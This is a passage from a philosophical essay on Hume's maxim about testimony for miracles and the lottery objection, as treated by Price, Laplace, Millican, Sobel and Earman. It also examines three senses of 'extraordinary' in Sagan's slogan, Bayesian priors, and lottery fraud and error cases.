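| The paper is wrong, given that it has named Smith | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 in 10,000 (after the report) | Reader should believe |

**The general error rate.** Hambourger needs this reading. Millican thinks Hume meant it, but that Hume's reasoning was wrong. Besides the phrase "considered apart and in itself", he points to the words "of such a kind" in the maxim. Hume does list the unusualness of the event among the things that affect the strength of testimony, but he then sets this item apart and weighs it against all the others. Millican uses the term "Independence Assumption" for the idea that each kind of testimony has a typical chance of being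 false, whatever it reports.

If we accept that assumption, and treat every false report as a claim that the event happened, we can derive the maxim. Let m be the prior probability of the event and f the chance that testimony of this kind is false. The chance that the event happens and the witness truthfully reports it is m × (1 − f). The chance that it doesn't happen and the witness falsely reports it is (1 − m) × f. A true report is more probable than a false one if

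(1 − m) × f < m × (1 − f)

Multiplying out gives f − mf < m − mf, and therefore f < m. The testimony raises the probability of the event above one half only if the chance of false testimony is smaller than the event's prior probability.

The mistake is in the expression (1 − m) × f, which is the chance that the event doesn't happen and the witness says something false. This includes false statements other than the one the witness actually made. Millican's example is a BBC radio announcement about the 1967 Grand National, a horse race. Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider ridden by John Buckingham, had won after a pile-up stopped all the leading horses at the 23rd fence. Suppose the BBC gets as many as one such announcement in 20 wrong. This outcome was far less probable than that, but listeners were right to believe the announcement. If a favourite had won an uneventful race and the BBC had misreported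 it, the mistake would almost certainly not have produced this story.

The Independence Assumption can also fail in a simpler way. Millican remarks that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight is not equally likely to mistake a log for a monster and a monster for a log, so a single error rate for loch sightings would hide the difference.

Millican uses an example to show how wrong the maxim is on this reading. A newspaper reports a daily draw with four possible outcomes, A, B, C and D. A is the usual one, and each of the others is 100 times rarer than the one before it. Whatever the outcome, the newspaper is right 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes fall equally among the three wrong answers.

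| Outcome reported | Prior probability | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99.99% |
| B | 0.99% | 49.24% |
| C | 0.0099% | 0.95% |
| D | 0.000099% | under 0.01% |

In this draw a rarer outcome is harder to establish, as Hume claimed. B, C and D each account for about a third of the false reports but for very different shares of the true ones, so the detail ratio falls steeply from B to D. But the maxim sets the threshold too low by a factor of three, because the newspaper has three ways to be wrong. It requires an error rate below about 1 percent for a report of B, when about 3 percent is low enough.

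The more wrong numbers a newspaper could print, the more the maxim overstates how reliable the newspaper must be. In a lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets, the maxim would require a newspaper that makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand. But if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong numbers, the report is more likely true than false whenever the newspaper is right more often than not.

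**The false-report probability.** Jordan Howard Sobel proposed a different reading in 1991. Let A be the event and α the giving of testimony for it. In Sobel's version, the testimony makes A more probable than not only if

P(A) > P(α and not-A)

The right-hand side is the false-report probability, the probability that someone gives this testimony and it is false. The formula is a theorem. If the testimony makes A more probable than not, then P(α and A) is greater than P(α and not-A). P(A) is at least as large as P(α and A), so it is also greater than P(α and not-A). On this reading, Hambourger's example does not refute Hume, because the probability of the event, one in a million, is far greater than the false-report probability, one in ten billion.

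However, a report can meet Sobel's condition and still be worthless. Millican (1993), in *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles*, shows this with a wealthy fraud called Psychic Sam, who places small advertisements in many local newspapers, each predicting the result of a local lottery. Sam hopes that people will forget the failures and that a single success will make him famous. Suppose a lottery has 9,999 tickets available, the last person to buy one gets number 3247, and Sam has predicted that this number will win. The buyer's chance of winning is 1 in 3,247, and the chance that Sam would name this number is only about 1 in 9,999. The prediction therefore meets the condition, but it does not improve the buyer's chances.

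Sam's advertisement is worthless because he is no more likely to name 3247 if it wins than if it loses. The *Times* names Smith 9,999 times in 10,000 if Smith wins. To judge a report, we therefore need to know how probable it would be if it were true, even when it would be very improbable if it were false.

Sobel accepted that his formula gives only a necessary condition, and he offered a corrected test, P(α and A) > P(α and not-A), as an improvement on Hume. Laplace made the same comparison for the tickets and the balls. But Hume seems to have thought his own test was sufficient as well as necessary, since he wrote that a witness who passes it can "then, and not till then" command his belief. Millican counts three places in the same paragraph where Hume implies this, and takes them as evidence against Sobel's reading.

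In 1993 Millican therefore suggested that Hume meant both probabilities in his maxim to be the ones we hold after hearing the testimony, which is also Earman's reading. On this reading the maxim is almost a tautology, so no lottery can refute it. Campbell had long before called Hume's conclusion "a most certain truth, though at the same time the least significant" that anyone had announced so solemnly.

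Millican defended the near-tautology as a useful reminder that could protect people from the base rate fallacy. But he already doubted Earman's reading, and he rejected it in his later work. Hume describes weighing the strength of the testimony against the improbability of the event. Millican objects that on Earman's reading, each side of the comparison is already the result of that weighing.

Millican's later reading seems to fit the text best. It explains why Hume speaks of kinds of testimony and why he presents the maxim as a method for deciding what to believe. But on this reading, lottery reports refute him. Sobel's reading makes the maxim true and useful but requires Hume to have meant something he never quite wrote. Earman's keeps the maxim true by making it almost uninformative.

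### Price made the same mistake

Price thought he was correcting Hume, but Millican points out that Price relied on the same Independence Assumption. Both men assumed that testimony of a given kind has a fixed probability of being true, whatever event it reports. Hume weighed that probability against the improbability of the event, while Price took it as the probability that the event had happened.

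Price's rule works for lottery numbers and fails for one of his own examples. A witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that someone reached into a heap of 100 balls in the dark and took out a black one. The other balls are white. Price considered heaps with 33, 10 and 1 black balls, and claimed that the odds in favour of the report are 9 to 1 in every case. Laplace's method gives different answers if the witness is equally likely to misreport either colour:

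| Black balls in the heap | True reports of black per 100 drawings | False reports of black per 100 drawings | Probability that the ball was black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 29.7 | 6.7 | 82% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |

Price argued that our senses are no more likely to deceive us with one heap than with another. That is true of each look at a ball, but a heap with fewer black balls gives the witness more chances to report black falsely.

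Earman reaches the same verdict on Price, and it leads him to conclude that Hume was partly right. Hume was wrong to say that testimony always loses force as the event becomes more unusual, because this doesn't happen with lottery tickets. He was right about some other cases, including draws from an urn with balls of two colours. Earman adds that for any witness who might be mistaken or lying, we can imagine an urn with one white ball and so many black ones that we should not believe the witness's report that the white one was drawn. In that sense the Romans were right that there are stories one should not believe even from Cato. But however many balls the urn holds, a sufficiently reliable witness could still convince us that the white one was drawn, so it doesn't follow that there are stories no witness could make credible.

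### Are miracles like tickets or like balls?

Earman thinks miracle reports can resemble either the lottery or the balls, depending on the details. Suppose someone reports seeing a man walk across a lake. If the only alternative is that the lake was empty, the case is like the balls, because every way for the lake to be empty looks the same to the witness. If the alternatives would look different from one another, the case can be more like the lottery. Earman's example of a different-looking alternative is a man hanging from a balloon by wires too thin to see.

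The number of alternatives seems to matter less than what witnesses would say about each of them. When ticket 80 wins, a careless witness hardly ever says "79". But when a man crosses a lake on invisible wires, nearly everyone watching will say that he walked on the water. So a miracle report is not like a lottery report just because it has many possible natural explanations. If even one of them is fairly common and reliably leads witnesses to tell the same story, the probability of a false report is high.

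In an essay on the website of Internet Infidels, which publishes secular writing on religion, Victor Reppert contrasts reports of lottery wins with reports of miracles. Newspapers usually report a win only when it has happened, so a person's chance of being named as a lottery winner is about as low as their chance of winning. But people often report miracles that did not happen, and sometimes those people are otherwise credible. Reppert concludes that Hume's suspicion of miracle reports seems justified.

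The lottery example doesn't count against this suspicion, because false reports that Smith won are, by stipulation, extremely rare. To extend the objection to a miracle, a critic would have to show that false reports of that miracle are correspondingly rare. Neither Butler's presumption against the story of Caesar nor Price's lottery shows this.

### What remains of the maxim

Millican proposes a revised maxim that lottery reports do not refute. For testimony to make an improbable event more probable than not, the probability that that kind of source would report the event if it had not happened must be lower than the probability of the event itself.

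We can derive this in the same way as the original. Let m again be the prior probability of the event, h the chance of the report if the event happens, and r the chance of the same report if it doesn't. The report makes the event more probable than not when r × (1 − m) < m × h, or equivalently when r < m × h / (1 − m). If h is at most 1 − m, that limit is at most m, so r must be less than m. The condition on h means that m can be no greater than 1 − h, the chance that the event would go unreported if it happened. Smith's case meets this condition, since his chance of winning was one in a million and the *Times* would fail to name a winning Smith one time in 10,000.

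Psychic Sam passes the revised test too, so passing it is still only a necessary condition. The revised test is also much harder to apply than the original. Hume hoped for a check on superstition that a sensible person could apply from general knowledge of how often witnesses are wrong. The revised test requires an estimate of how often people would make this very report if it were untrue, and for most strange stories that takes a good deal of investigation.

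Hume's own judgements sometimes fit the revised maxim better than the original. He would believe that the whole earth had been dark for eight days if the testimony was extensive and uniform enough. But if historians agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule England for three years, he would assume that someone had staged her death. Both stories conflict with uniform experience. They obviously differ in how a false report might arise. A court could fake a death, but it is hard to see how people all over the world could separately invent the same eight days of darkness.

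Hume may also have changed his wording because of Price. Until 1768 the essay claimed that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability. In that year's edition, which came out soon after Price's dissertation, Hume changed this to "has ever amounted to". Earman considers whether Price prompted the change but leaves the question open, because Hume had included a qualification in a footnote from the start.

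The lottery objection refutes the claim that an event's improbability by itself reduces the force of testimony, and with it any general proof that compares the odds against a miracle with the usual reliability of witnesses. It leaves open the weaker claim that no actual testimony for a miracle has been good enough, which depends on evidence about false reports. Hume tries to provide some in the second half of his essay, where he cites the many forged miracles that people have exposed, our love of surprise and wonder, and the temptation to lie for a holy cause.

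This evidence is relevant in a way that the mere rarity of miracles is not, but it is rough. Earman points out that the rate of false reports depends on which witnesses we count. Religious enthusiasts in general may often report miracles that did not happen, but believers who do not base their faith on miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record, might do so very rarely.

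## Three meanings of "extraordinary": rare, specific, and in conflict with what is known

Readers believe the newspaper when it reports Smith's win, but would not believe it if it reported two men floating over Fifth Avenue. People might call either event extraordinary, but the word has at least three meanings, which matter to evidence in different ways.

A claim is *rare* if the kind of event it describes happens on only a small fraction of the occasions when it could. The birth of triplets is rare, and so is a genetic condition that affects one person in a million.

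A claim is *specific* if it picks out one of many possible outcomes, one of which had to occur. "The winning number was 79" is specific because the draw had to produce a number and could have produced many others.

A claim is *in conflict with what is known* if it can be true only when a well-supported generalisation is false or fails to hold on that occasion. The generalisation has to cover the circumstances. The claim that a stone stayed in the air after someone let go of it conflicts with what is known, but the same claim about a helium balloon does not.

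All three properties can make a claim improbable beforehand. In the formula for reports, rarity and conflict lower k, the probability that an event of this kind happened. Specificity lowers d, the share of such events that have the stated detail, but it usually makes false reports with that detail rarer too, as with Laplace's tickets. Lowering k has no similar effect on false reports. For example, the fact that men cannot float does not reduce the number of false stories about floating men.

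### Improbable before the fact or after it

Mill thought that Butler and several of Hume's critics had confused two kinds of improbability. In *Of The Grounds Of Disbelief* he uses a die and a death to separate them. The odds are five to one against throwing an ace with a fair die, but we believe a credible witness who says that an ace came up. The odds against a man called A. B. dying on a given day may be ten thousand to one, but we believe someone who tells us that he died yesterday. These events are improbable before the fact, meaning before they happen or before we hear of them. They are not improbable after the fact, because they contradict nothing in our experience. An event that contradicts a law of nature is still improbable after someone has reported it. (Venn, in *The Logic of Chance*, objected that time has nothing to do with this, and Mill came to agree that the real contrast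 is between a guess and a report.)

Mill says that the improbability of an event is no reason to disbelieve it if either that event or something equally improbable was certain to happen. This condition describes specific claims well, but he then goes further. Even if the other five faces of the die all showed a two, he says, an ace would still come up once in six throws, so it would not contradict experience.

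That is true, but the report of an ace is now less credible. With an ordinary die, a witness who is wrong one time in ten can misreport a throw as any of five other numbers, and a report of an ace is 90 percent likely to be true. With the altered die, the witness can misreport a two only as an ace, and the probability falls to 64 percent. Neither report conflicts with a law of nature. Mill's distinction therefore puts rare claims and specific claims in the same class, although rare ones can need better testimony. He partly admits this when he adds that we may rightly disbelieve an unusual event if some other explanation departs less from the ordinary course of things.

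An ordinary report of A. B.'s death is credible because people with no such news usually say nothing, which is also why Campbell's stranger at the ferry is credible. Mill instead says we can believe the report because A. B. had to die on some day, and the odds were heavily against each one. But that would be just as true if a joker announced every morning that A. B. had died the day before, and we would be right to ignore him.

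### How much a claim can contradict

Claims can conflict with what is known to different degrees, and Mill ranks them by the kind of generalisation they would overturn. Some generalisations are only approximate. For example, what a hundred witnesses agree on is usually true, but there are many exceptions. Others rest on experiments repeated so often, and in such varied conditions, that he thinks we can rule out error.

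| What the claim contradicts | Example | Mill's advice |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of number and space, or the law of causation itself | An event with no cause | Never believe it |
| An established law of cause and effect | A known cause has no effect, although nothing counteracts it | Disbelieve it, unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn the law |
| A very broad regularity whose cause is unknown | An animal built unlike all known animals | Treat the regularity almost as a law |
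| A narrow regularity | Flying fish, the platypus | Suspend judgement and wait for confirmation |

Miracles are hard to place in the table. Someone who reports a miracle usually says that God intervened, and Mill points out that this adds a new cause instead of denying that events have causes. In his view, the miracle is improbable because such a cause may not have existed. This is why the definition of conflict includes generalisations that merely fail to hold on one occasion.

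The explanatory website Arbital also ranks some generalisations above others. Its page *Extraordinary claims* describes someone who understands carbon dioxide but has not yet seen temperature records from the period in question. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so adding enough of it to the air should warm the Earth. Suppose the average summer temperature in the country of Freedonia has never exceeded 30°C, and warming would push it past 30. Then either carbon dioxide must stop behaving as usual or Freedonia's record must end. According to Arbital, we should expect the record to end, because the behaviour of carbon dioxide varies much less and comes earlier in the chain of causes. So the claim that a perfectly uniform record will break need not be extraordinary, if deeper generalisations predict the break.

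### Stories that resist evidence

Venn noticed that people use "an extraordinary story" in two senses. He thought that in probability theory it should mean only a story about a statistically unusual event. We would seldom be right to guess that such an event had happened, but we can accept it on moderate evidence. In the other sense, the story has what he calls "an actual evidence-resisting power".

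Venn offers a test that separates the two. Someone who thinks that an event happens, however seldom, will not doubt it much after seeing it. But few scientifically minded people would accept a miracle even if it seemed to happen in front of them. They might be shaken at first, but they would later find some way to explain it. Venn concludes that balls in a bag make poor models of miracles, because everyone agrees that the one white ball will come out eventually, whereas people who dispute a miracle don't agree that miracles ever happen.

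The test works because we can also be mistaken about what we see ourselves. A sober person very rarely seems to see a dead man get up when none has, but it does happen, because of tricks, mistaken diagnoses and hallucinations. If the dead never rise, all such experiences come from errors of this kind.

Venn's second sense covers more than conflict with what is known. His main examples of stories that are hard to establish by evidence are ones that excite a witness's prejudices, passions or superstitions, and so make the witness less reliable on that subject than on others. A story can do this without contradicting anything we know, as gossip about a hated neighbour's affair can. Such stories are suspect because people often tell them falsely, whereas a claim that conflicts with what is known would be suspect even if the witness had no feelings about the matter.

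### Testing the three meanings

The three properties come apart in ordinary examples.

| Claim | Rare kind? | Specific? | In conflict with what is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. B., a stranger, died yesterday | Yes, for one person on one day | Yes, as the date of his death | No |
| A bridge player held these 13 cards | No | Yes | No |
| Water turns solid in Dutch winters (told to the King of Siam) | Unknown in Siam | No | Only with a generalisation that does not cover cold countries |
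| A dead man came back to life | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone has built a perpetual motion machine | Yes | No | Yes |

There are 635,013,559,600 possible bridge hands, so a player who writes down their 13 cards after a game is reporting an event less probable than winning the Powerball jackpot. But every deal gives each player some hand, and a player who copies a card wrongly could write down any of many other hands. We need no more evidence for this hand than for any other.

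In an old anecdote, Dutch travellers tell the King of Siam about ice, and he doesn't believe them. Mill thinks the king should have suspended judgment until unconnected sources confirmed the story. Travellers also told stories of men with tails and of flying fish, and a king who had never left Siam could not easily have known which were true.

Deming is inconsistent about ice. He says that someone who had always lived in the tropics would regard the claim that water can be solid as extraordinary and as a violation of the known laws of nature. But later in the article he requires an extraordinary claim to contradict observations made in exactly matching circumstances. By that standard, the claim was not extraordinary even in Siam, since nobody there had seen water stay liquid in freezing weather. The later view is better, and it agrees with what Hume said about the Indian prince.

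Suppose someone says, "A person somewhere has built a machine that runs forever and does useful work without a supply of energy." This claim is vague, since it gives no name, date, place or design, and any such machine would make it true. Yet it is far harder to believe than a full list of last night's lottery numbers, because it contradicts the conservation of energy. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013), which discusses how particle physicists decide when they have found something new, gives a similar example. Physicists would need extremely strong evidence to claim that proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider had failed to conserve energy, because their prior belief in such a failure is very low.

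If the person adds that the inventor is called Anna, works in Leipzig and finished the machine in March, the claim becomes more specific and a little less probable, but the reason for doubting it stays the same. The claim already conflicted with what is known when it was vague, whereas a report of a lottery number is specific but has no such conflict.

The machine also shows that Deming's requirement of an exact match is too strict. He uses it to argue that a flying machine was not an extraordinary claim, because the countless heavy objects people had seen fall, such as stones, had no wings or engine. He applies the same reasoning to cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can produce heat at around room temperature. In his view, if even one condition differs from those of the failed experiments, the earlier failures no longer count against cold fusion.

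But every new perpetual motion machine differs in some way from those that failed, so if only identical trials counted, the claim that a new design works would never be extraordinary. It is extraordinary because it conflicts with the conservation of energy, which applies to any arrangement of wheels and magnets, including one that nobody has tried. The claim that an aeroplane could fly did not conflict with the generalisation that heavy objects fall when nothing holds them up, because air pushes the wings upwards.

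### Who chooses the kind?

How rare an event is depends on how we classify it, and any event can be classified in many ways. Lange (2008), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, points out that twenty heads in a row are exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of twenty flips, but much less likely than ten heads and ten tails in some order. There are 184,756 sequences with ten of each and only one with twenty heads. A sequence with ten heads is therefore common if we classify it by the number of heads, but has a probability of about one in a million if we classify it by the exact order of the flips.

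*Justification, Normalcy and Randomness* (2025), by the philosopher Martin Smith, shows how easily we can make an unremarkable result look remarkable. Suppose someone flips 100 coins and gets an irregular mixture of heads and tails. We then find that each coin has a yellow dot on one side, and that every coin landed with its dot showing. The result now belongs to a tiny class, although nothing about the flips has changed.

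He also has a version with four coins and dots of three colours. Coins 1 and 2 have their yellow dots on heads, and coins 3 and 4 have theirs on tails, so heads, heads, tails, tails shows four yellow dots. The green and pink dots are arranged differently, so that every result with two heads, the most likely number, shows either all or none of the dots of some colour. So if belonging to a rare kind made an event extraordinary, anyone could make an event so by finding a suitable description.

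Venn had described the same difficulty using a soldier, the one man hit by a shot fired into a regiment. The soldier is astonished that it hit him, because he divides people into himself and everyone else. A friend who hears the story is less surprised, because he divides people into friends and others. A stranger sees nothing remarkable in it. Venn says we carry "ready-made classes" in our minds and notice when an event falls into a small one. The example leaves open whose class should decide how much evidence the story needs.

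The credibility of a report doesn't depend on where we draw the line between its kind and its detail. The posterior odds are (k × d × t) / (f × e), where k × d is the probability that the event happened with this detail and f × e is the false-report probability. Drawing the line somewhere else changes the separate factors but not these products.

In Laplace's white ball example, if the kind is "someone drew a ball", then k is 1, d is 1/1,000, f is 1/10 and e is 999/1,000. If the kind is "someone drew a white ball", there is no further detail, so d and e are both 1, k is 1/1,000 and f is 999/10,000. Under both descriptions, the witness reports correctly nine times in ten, and the odds that the report is true are 9 to 999.

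A description matters only if it gives us information about how the source makes mistakes. If a witness reads out heads and tails without knowing about the dots, the dots cannot affect the witness's errors, so learning about them gives us no reason to trust the report less. The soldier's view of himself as special does not affect how often the army records the wrong casualty. Colour does matter for Laplace's balls, because his witness confuses one colour with the other.

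This answer requires an estimate of how often the source would make this exact report falsely. For a lottery, we can get one from the number of tickets and the record of misprints. For most stories, we have to look at similar past stories and decide which ones count as similar, so we again face the problem of choosing a kind.

Suppose that a witness tells the truth nine times in ten, but that people's stories of the sort he is now telling are false 99 times in a hundred. Venn thinks no rule for combining these two figures, such as Hume's proposal to subtract one from the other, has any general value, because the figures are compatible with any answer. This witness's stories of that sort could all be true or all be false. We need to know how often such stories are true when they come from witnesses with his character, position and sympathies. Each time we narrow the class in this way, it becomes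 more relevant but contains fewer cases, and sometimes none.

In an example from Venn, a person whose honesty we know well tells us that we could gain something by taking some trouble or spending some money. We know how reliable the person is, but Venn doubts that anyone could give even a rough figure for how often people announce this sort of good luck when there is none.

For such cases, he suggested trusting a witness equally on all subjects, provided that the event is of a sort that sometimes happens. He admitted that this would often mislead us in particular cases, but thought that the errors would balance out over many statements. This seems too pessimistic. We may not know whether false reports of mad dogs outnumber true ones by three to one or by thirty to one, but either figure is a reason to check the dog. When we can't estimate even a rough range, we should admit that we don't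 know how credible the story is, whichever kind we assign it to.

### Does a Bayesian need the word "conflict"?

Bayes' theorem uses a prior probability and a likelihood ratio, with no separate term for conflict with what is known. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) calls Sagan's maxim essentially a paraphrase of the theorem, since a claim with a very small prior needs a lot of evidence. A Bayesian could therefore say that conflict with what is known is only one reason for a low prior, and that the reason doesn't matter once the prior is set.

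But we need to know which prior probability to use. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* discusses nine experiments, with over a thousand participants, that seemed to show psychic abilities. For illustration, Wagenmakers and other critics of the experiments gave such abilities a prior probability of one in 10²⁰. A result that just meets the usual 5 percent standard of statistical significance can multiply the odds by at most 20, which makes almost no difference when the prior is that low.

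Suppose a newspaper lists the winning numbers from three Powerball drawings in one week. The prior probability of that list is about one in 2.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 250,000 times lower than the critics' prior for psychic abilities, yet an ordinary newspaper report is enough to establish it. So we can't judge from a low prior for the whole claim whether an ordinary source is good enough. We need to compare the prior for the kind of event with how often sources falsely report events of that kind. If the Bayesian means this, the objection is correct. Conflict with what is known affects a report's credibility by lowering k, and a claim with such a conflict deserves the same credence as one that is merely rare if all their numbers are the same.

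It still matters whether a low probability comes from conflict with what is known, because in that case counting past cases does not give the right prior. According to *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016), if we have seen n ordinary cases and no exceptions, a standard calculation puts the probability of an exception next time at 1/(n + 2). After a million pieces of lead have fallen, the next one would have one chance in 1,000,002 of hanging in the air, which is about Smith's chance of winning the lottery. The same calculation implies an even chance that at least one of the next million pieces will stay up, which no physicist would accept. We expect lead to fall partly because the theory of gravity that predicts it also accounts for falling stones, the tides and the orbit of the Moon, and the count leaves out this evidence.

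According to Martin Smith's theory of justified belief, we are justified in believing something only if its being false would require more explanation than its being true. Any sequence of 100 fair coin flips needs no more explanation than any other, so we aren't justified in believing outright that a given sequence won't come up, despite the enormous odds against it. A floating man would need a great deal of explanation, so we can justifiably believe that nobody will float down the street tomorrow. Smith accepts that his theory has a drawback, which is that we also can't justifiably believe that 100 flips will produce at least one tail, only that this is extremely likely.

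His theory is about when we may believe something outright, whereas the lottery problem is about how probable a report is. The need for explanation does not add another term to Bayes' theorem when we calculate that probability, but it points to something a single prior leaves out, which is how our other beliefs would change if the claim were true. We learn nothing from Smith's lottery win about who will win next week, and one birth of triplets hardly changes our estimate of how common triplets are. But if one perpetual motion machine worked, a second would be far easier to believe, because the main reason for doubting it would be gone. A Bayesian can represent this by giving probabilities to laws of nature as well as to particular events, but this takes more than one number.

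Knowing where a low prior comes from also helps when people disagree about it. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes how its author once gave a prior very close to zero to the idea that an earlier technological species lived on Earth, because the author presumed that such a species would have left obvious traces. The author's prior is still low, but no longer that low. The earlier prior rested mostly on the generalisation about traces, which is easier to examine than a bare number.

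Whether a claim conflicts with what is known depends on who is judging it, because background knowledge varies from person to person. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence? A discussion* (2021), researchers argue about a claim that honeybees can do arithmetic. The experimenters had trained bees to add one to a number of shapes or subtract one from it, depending on the colour, and then tested them with a starting number the bees had not seen in training. Richard Shiffrin was sceptical at first, thinking of how hard it is to teach mathematics in school. Marco Zorzi found the claim interesting but not extraordinary, because earlier models had shown that basic number skills can emerge even in almost randomly wired neural networks. He concluded that judgements of what is extraordinary are subjective. Mary Murphy added that "ordinary" claims are the ones that fit prevailing theories,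 which depend partly on who has been doing the science.

These are good reasons not to treat surprise as an objection. But Shiffrin and Zorzi could still discuss whether anything we know about small brains rules out the ability to add one. If nobody can name a well-supported generalisation that the claim would break, the claim may be surprising, but it does not conflict with what is known. Venn makes a similar point with a story about a sailor who says he found stones in the exact shape of a cross on the beach of a remote coral island. If the island is uninhabited, we will probably disbelieve him or suspect exaggeration. If people live there, the story may be ordinary, so it would be odd to argue about the sailor's honesty without first asking about the inhabitants.

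### A slogan that survives the lottery

Sagan's slogan fails if "extraordinary" means "improbable beforehand" and "extraordinary evidence" means something better than an ordinary newspaper. It can survive if it is about kinds of events:

*Claims of a rare kind, or in conflict with what we know, require evidence that would seldom arise if they were false.*

Evidence that "seldom" arises from false claims must arise from them less often than from true claims of the same kind. A newspaper's report of a lottery result easily meets this standard, because lottery draws are held often and newspapers misreport few of them. A newspaper's report of floating men does not, because tricks and hoaxes have produced many such stories and, as far as we know, levitation has produced none. A particular detail, such as the name Smith, needs no further evidence unless it appears in a larger share of false reports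 than of true ones.

The distinction also corrects a recent version of the slogan. The Skeptic's *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* (2024) imagines a man called Homer explaining why he is late, and concludes that his ordinary and extraordinary excuses deserve equal credit only if he is always right. That is reasonable when some excuses are much rarer than others, but it is wrong for claims that are merely specific, as Laplace's ticket example shows.

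Arbital counts violations of deep generalisations as extraordinary, and also precise details that nothing yet supports. This is right about details that someone has made up. But when someone who has seen the winning lottery ticket reports its number, the report is evidence for that number.

To apply the restated slogan, a critic has to say what the claim is and why claims of that kind are improbable. *The Bayesian audit*, a proposal for checking whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, similarly recommends first isolating the exact claim, then stating the assumptions behind the prior and trying a range of priors to see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

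So8res (2016), in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, warns that people often resist unwelcome but ordinary claims by demanding extraordinary evidence. Specific details make this easy. Almost any true account of a morning at the office becomes extremely improbable if we multiply together the chances of who arrived when, what they wore and what they said. A critic could use this reasoning to dismiss even a routine complaint about an employee, but would then have to dismiss the employee's defence for the same reason.

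## Striking numbers and interested witnesses

Most winning numbers give us no reason to doubt the report, but a few do, because they are more likely than others to be reported falsely. In Minnesota, a mistake with a backup system made a false report of 000 more likely. A witness who profits from naming a particular number can also make a false report of that number more likely.

### A witness with money on number 79

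Laplace worked out what happens when his witness has a reason to lie. The urn again holds a thousand numbers, and one in ten of the witness's reports is still false. But the witness has now bet a large sum on number 79, and he thinks announcing that it was drawn will improve his credit.

Without the bet, a false report would name 79 one time in 999. Laplace supposed that with the bet it does so one time in nine. The false-report probability is then

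999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000

The chance of a true report of 79 is still 9/10,000, but 111 in 1,000 false reports are now of 79, so the probability that 79 came up falls from 9/10 to 9/120, or 7.5 percent. Since 79 comes up in one drawing in 1,000, the detail ratio is 1/111.

Laplace noticed that the bet also makes the witness more likely to tell the truth if 79 comes up, but this makes his report of 79 barely more credible. Even if he is certain to report 79 when it comes up, the chance of a true report rises only to 10/10,000, and the probability that 79 came up rises to 10/121, about 8 percent. His reports of other numbers become slightly more credible, because a large share of his lies now name 79. If he announces 80, the odds that he is right are about 10 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

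Mill objected that a witness could have bet on anything. If the balls in Laplace's other urn are numbered, a witness who has bet on one of them is 999 times as likely to have bet on a black ball as on the white one, so the bet gives no special reason to doubt a report of white. Mill is right as long as we don't know which number the witness bet on. He is then as likely to lie in favour of one number as another, and his report of 79 still has a 9/10 probability of being true. That probability drops to 9/120 if we learn that he bet on 79.

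Laplace applied the same reasoning to an argument of Pascal's. Witnesses report that God has promised an infinity of happy lives to those who follow a certain rule, and even a tiny chance of such a reward is supposed to make the rule worth following. Laplace compared these witnesses to one who announces that the highest number in an urn was drawn and who has a strong interest in saying so. Suppose one in ten of this witness's reports is false, and half of the false ones name the highest number. With a thousand numbers in the urn, the announcement has a less than 2 percent chance of being true. With a million, the chance is below one in 50,000. The size of the urn made no difference when the witness had no stake, but it does for this witness, and in the same way a larger promised reward makes the report of the promise less credible.

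### Shop workers who won too often

A shop assistant who checks a customer's lottery ticket can gain a great deal by lying about the result. In 2001 Bob Edmonds, an elderly man from Coboconk, Ontario, gave a clerk two tickets to check. One had won a free ticket, which she gave him. The other had won $250,000, but she didn't tell him and later claimed the prize herself. Edmonds fought for the money for three and a half years. The Canadian broadcaster CBC asked a statistician to check the records for similar cases.

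*Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* (Rosenthal, 2013) reports that people who worked in shops that sold lottery tickets had about 200 of the 5,713 wins of $50,000 or more in Ontario between 1999 and 2006. Rosenthal estimated how many they should have had from their share of all spending on tickets. If there were 60,000 sellers among 8.9 million adults, and each spent 1.5 times as much as the average adult, they should have had about 57 wins. The probability of 200 or more wins by luck would then be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion. The lottery corporation's highest estimates of the number of sellers and their spending raise the expected number to 123, but even then the probability is less than one in seven billion.

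Such a tiny probability does not establish fraud by itself. Any exact list of 5,713 winners is far less probable, including a list with 57 retailers on it. The figure of 200 is evidence of fraud because a large excess would be quite likely if shop workers were stealing tickets and almost impossible by luck. Miscounting the sellers could also have produced an apparent excess, so it matters that the excess remains when the corporation's own figures are used.

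A retailer's ticket has the same chance of winning as anyone else's, so a particular retailer's win was no less probable beforehand than a similar customer's. But retailers' claims deserved more scrutiny. If 57 of the 200 wins were honest, about 70 percent of retailers' claims to major prizes were dishonest. Even using the figures most favorable to retailers, nearly 40 percent were.

These averages cannot show which claims were false, so the police and the lottery corporation had to investigate individual cases. One shop owner pleaded guilty to cashing a $5.7 million ticket that belonged to four friends. In another case, the police charged members of a shop owner's family with theft over a ticket that had won $12.5 million, but nobody knew who had bought it. The authorities asked the rightful owner to come forward, and hundreds of people claimed the ticket. Seven construction workers got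 the money because they correctly answered every question about their lottery-buying habits. Their answers made their claim more credible, since the real buyers would know such details and impostors would have to guess.

### A message that you have won

Thousands of people can also receive false news of a win without anyone trying to cheat them. On 27 June 2025, after a drawing of the European lottery Eurojackpot, Norway's state lottery company, Norsk Tipping, showed more than 47,000 winners prizes that were 10,000 times too large. About 30,000 of them also received an alert on their phones. The smallest prize shown was 1,261,740 kroner, and the people who saw it had won 125 kroner.

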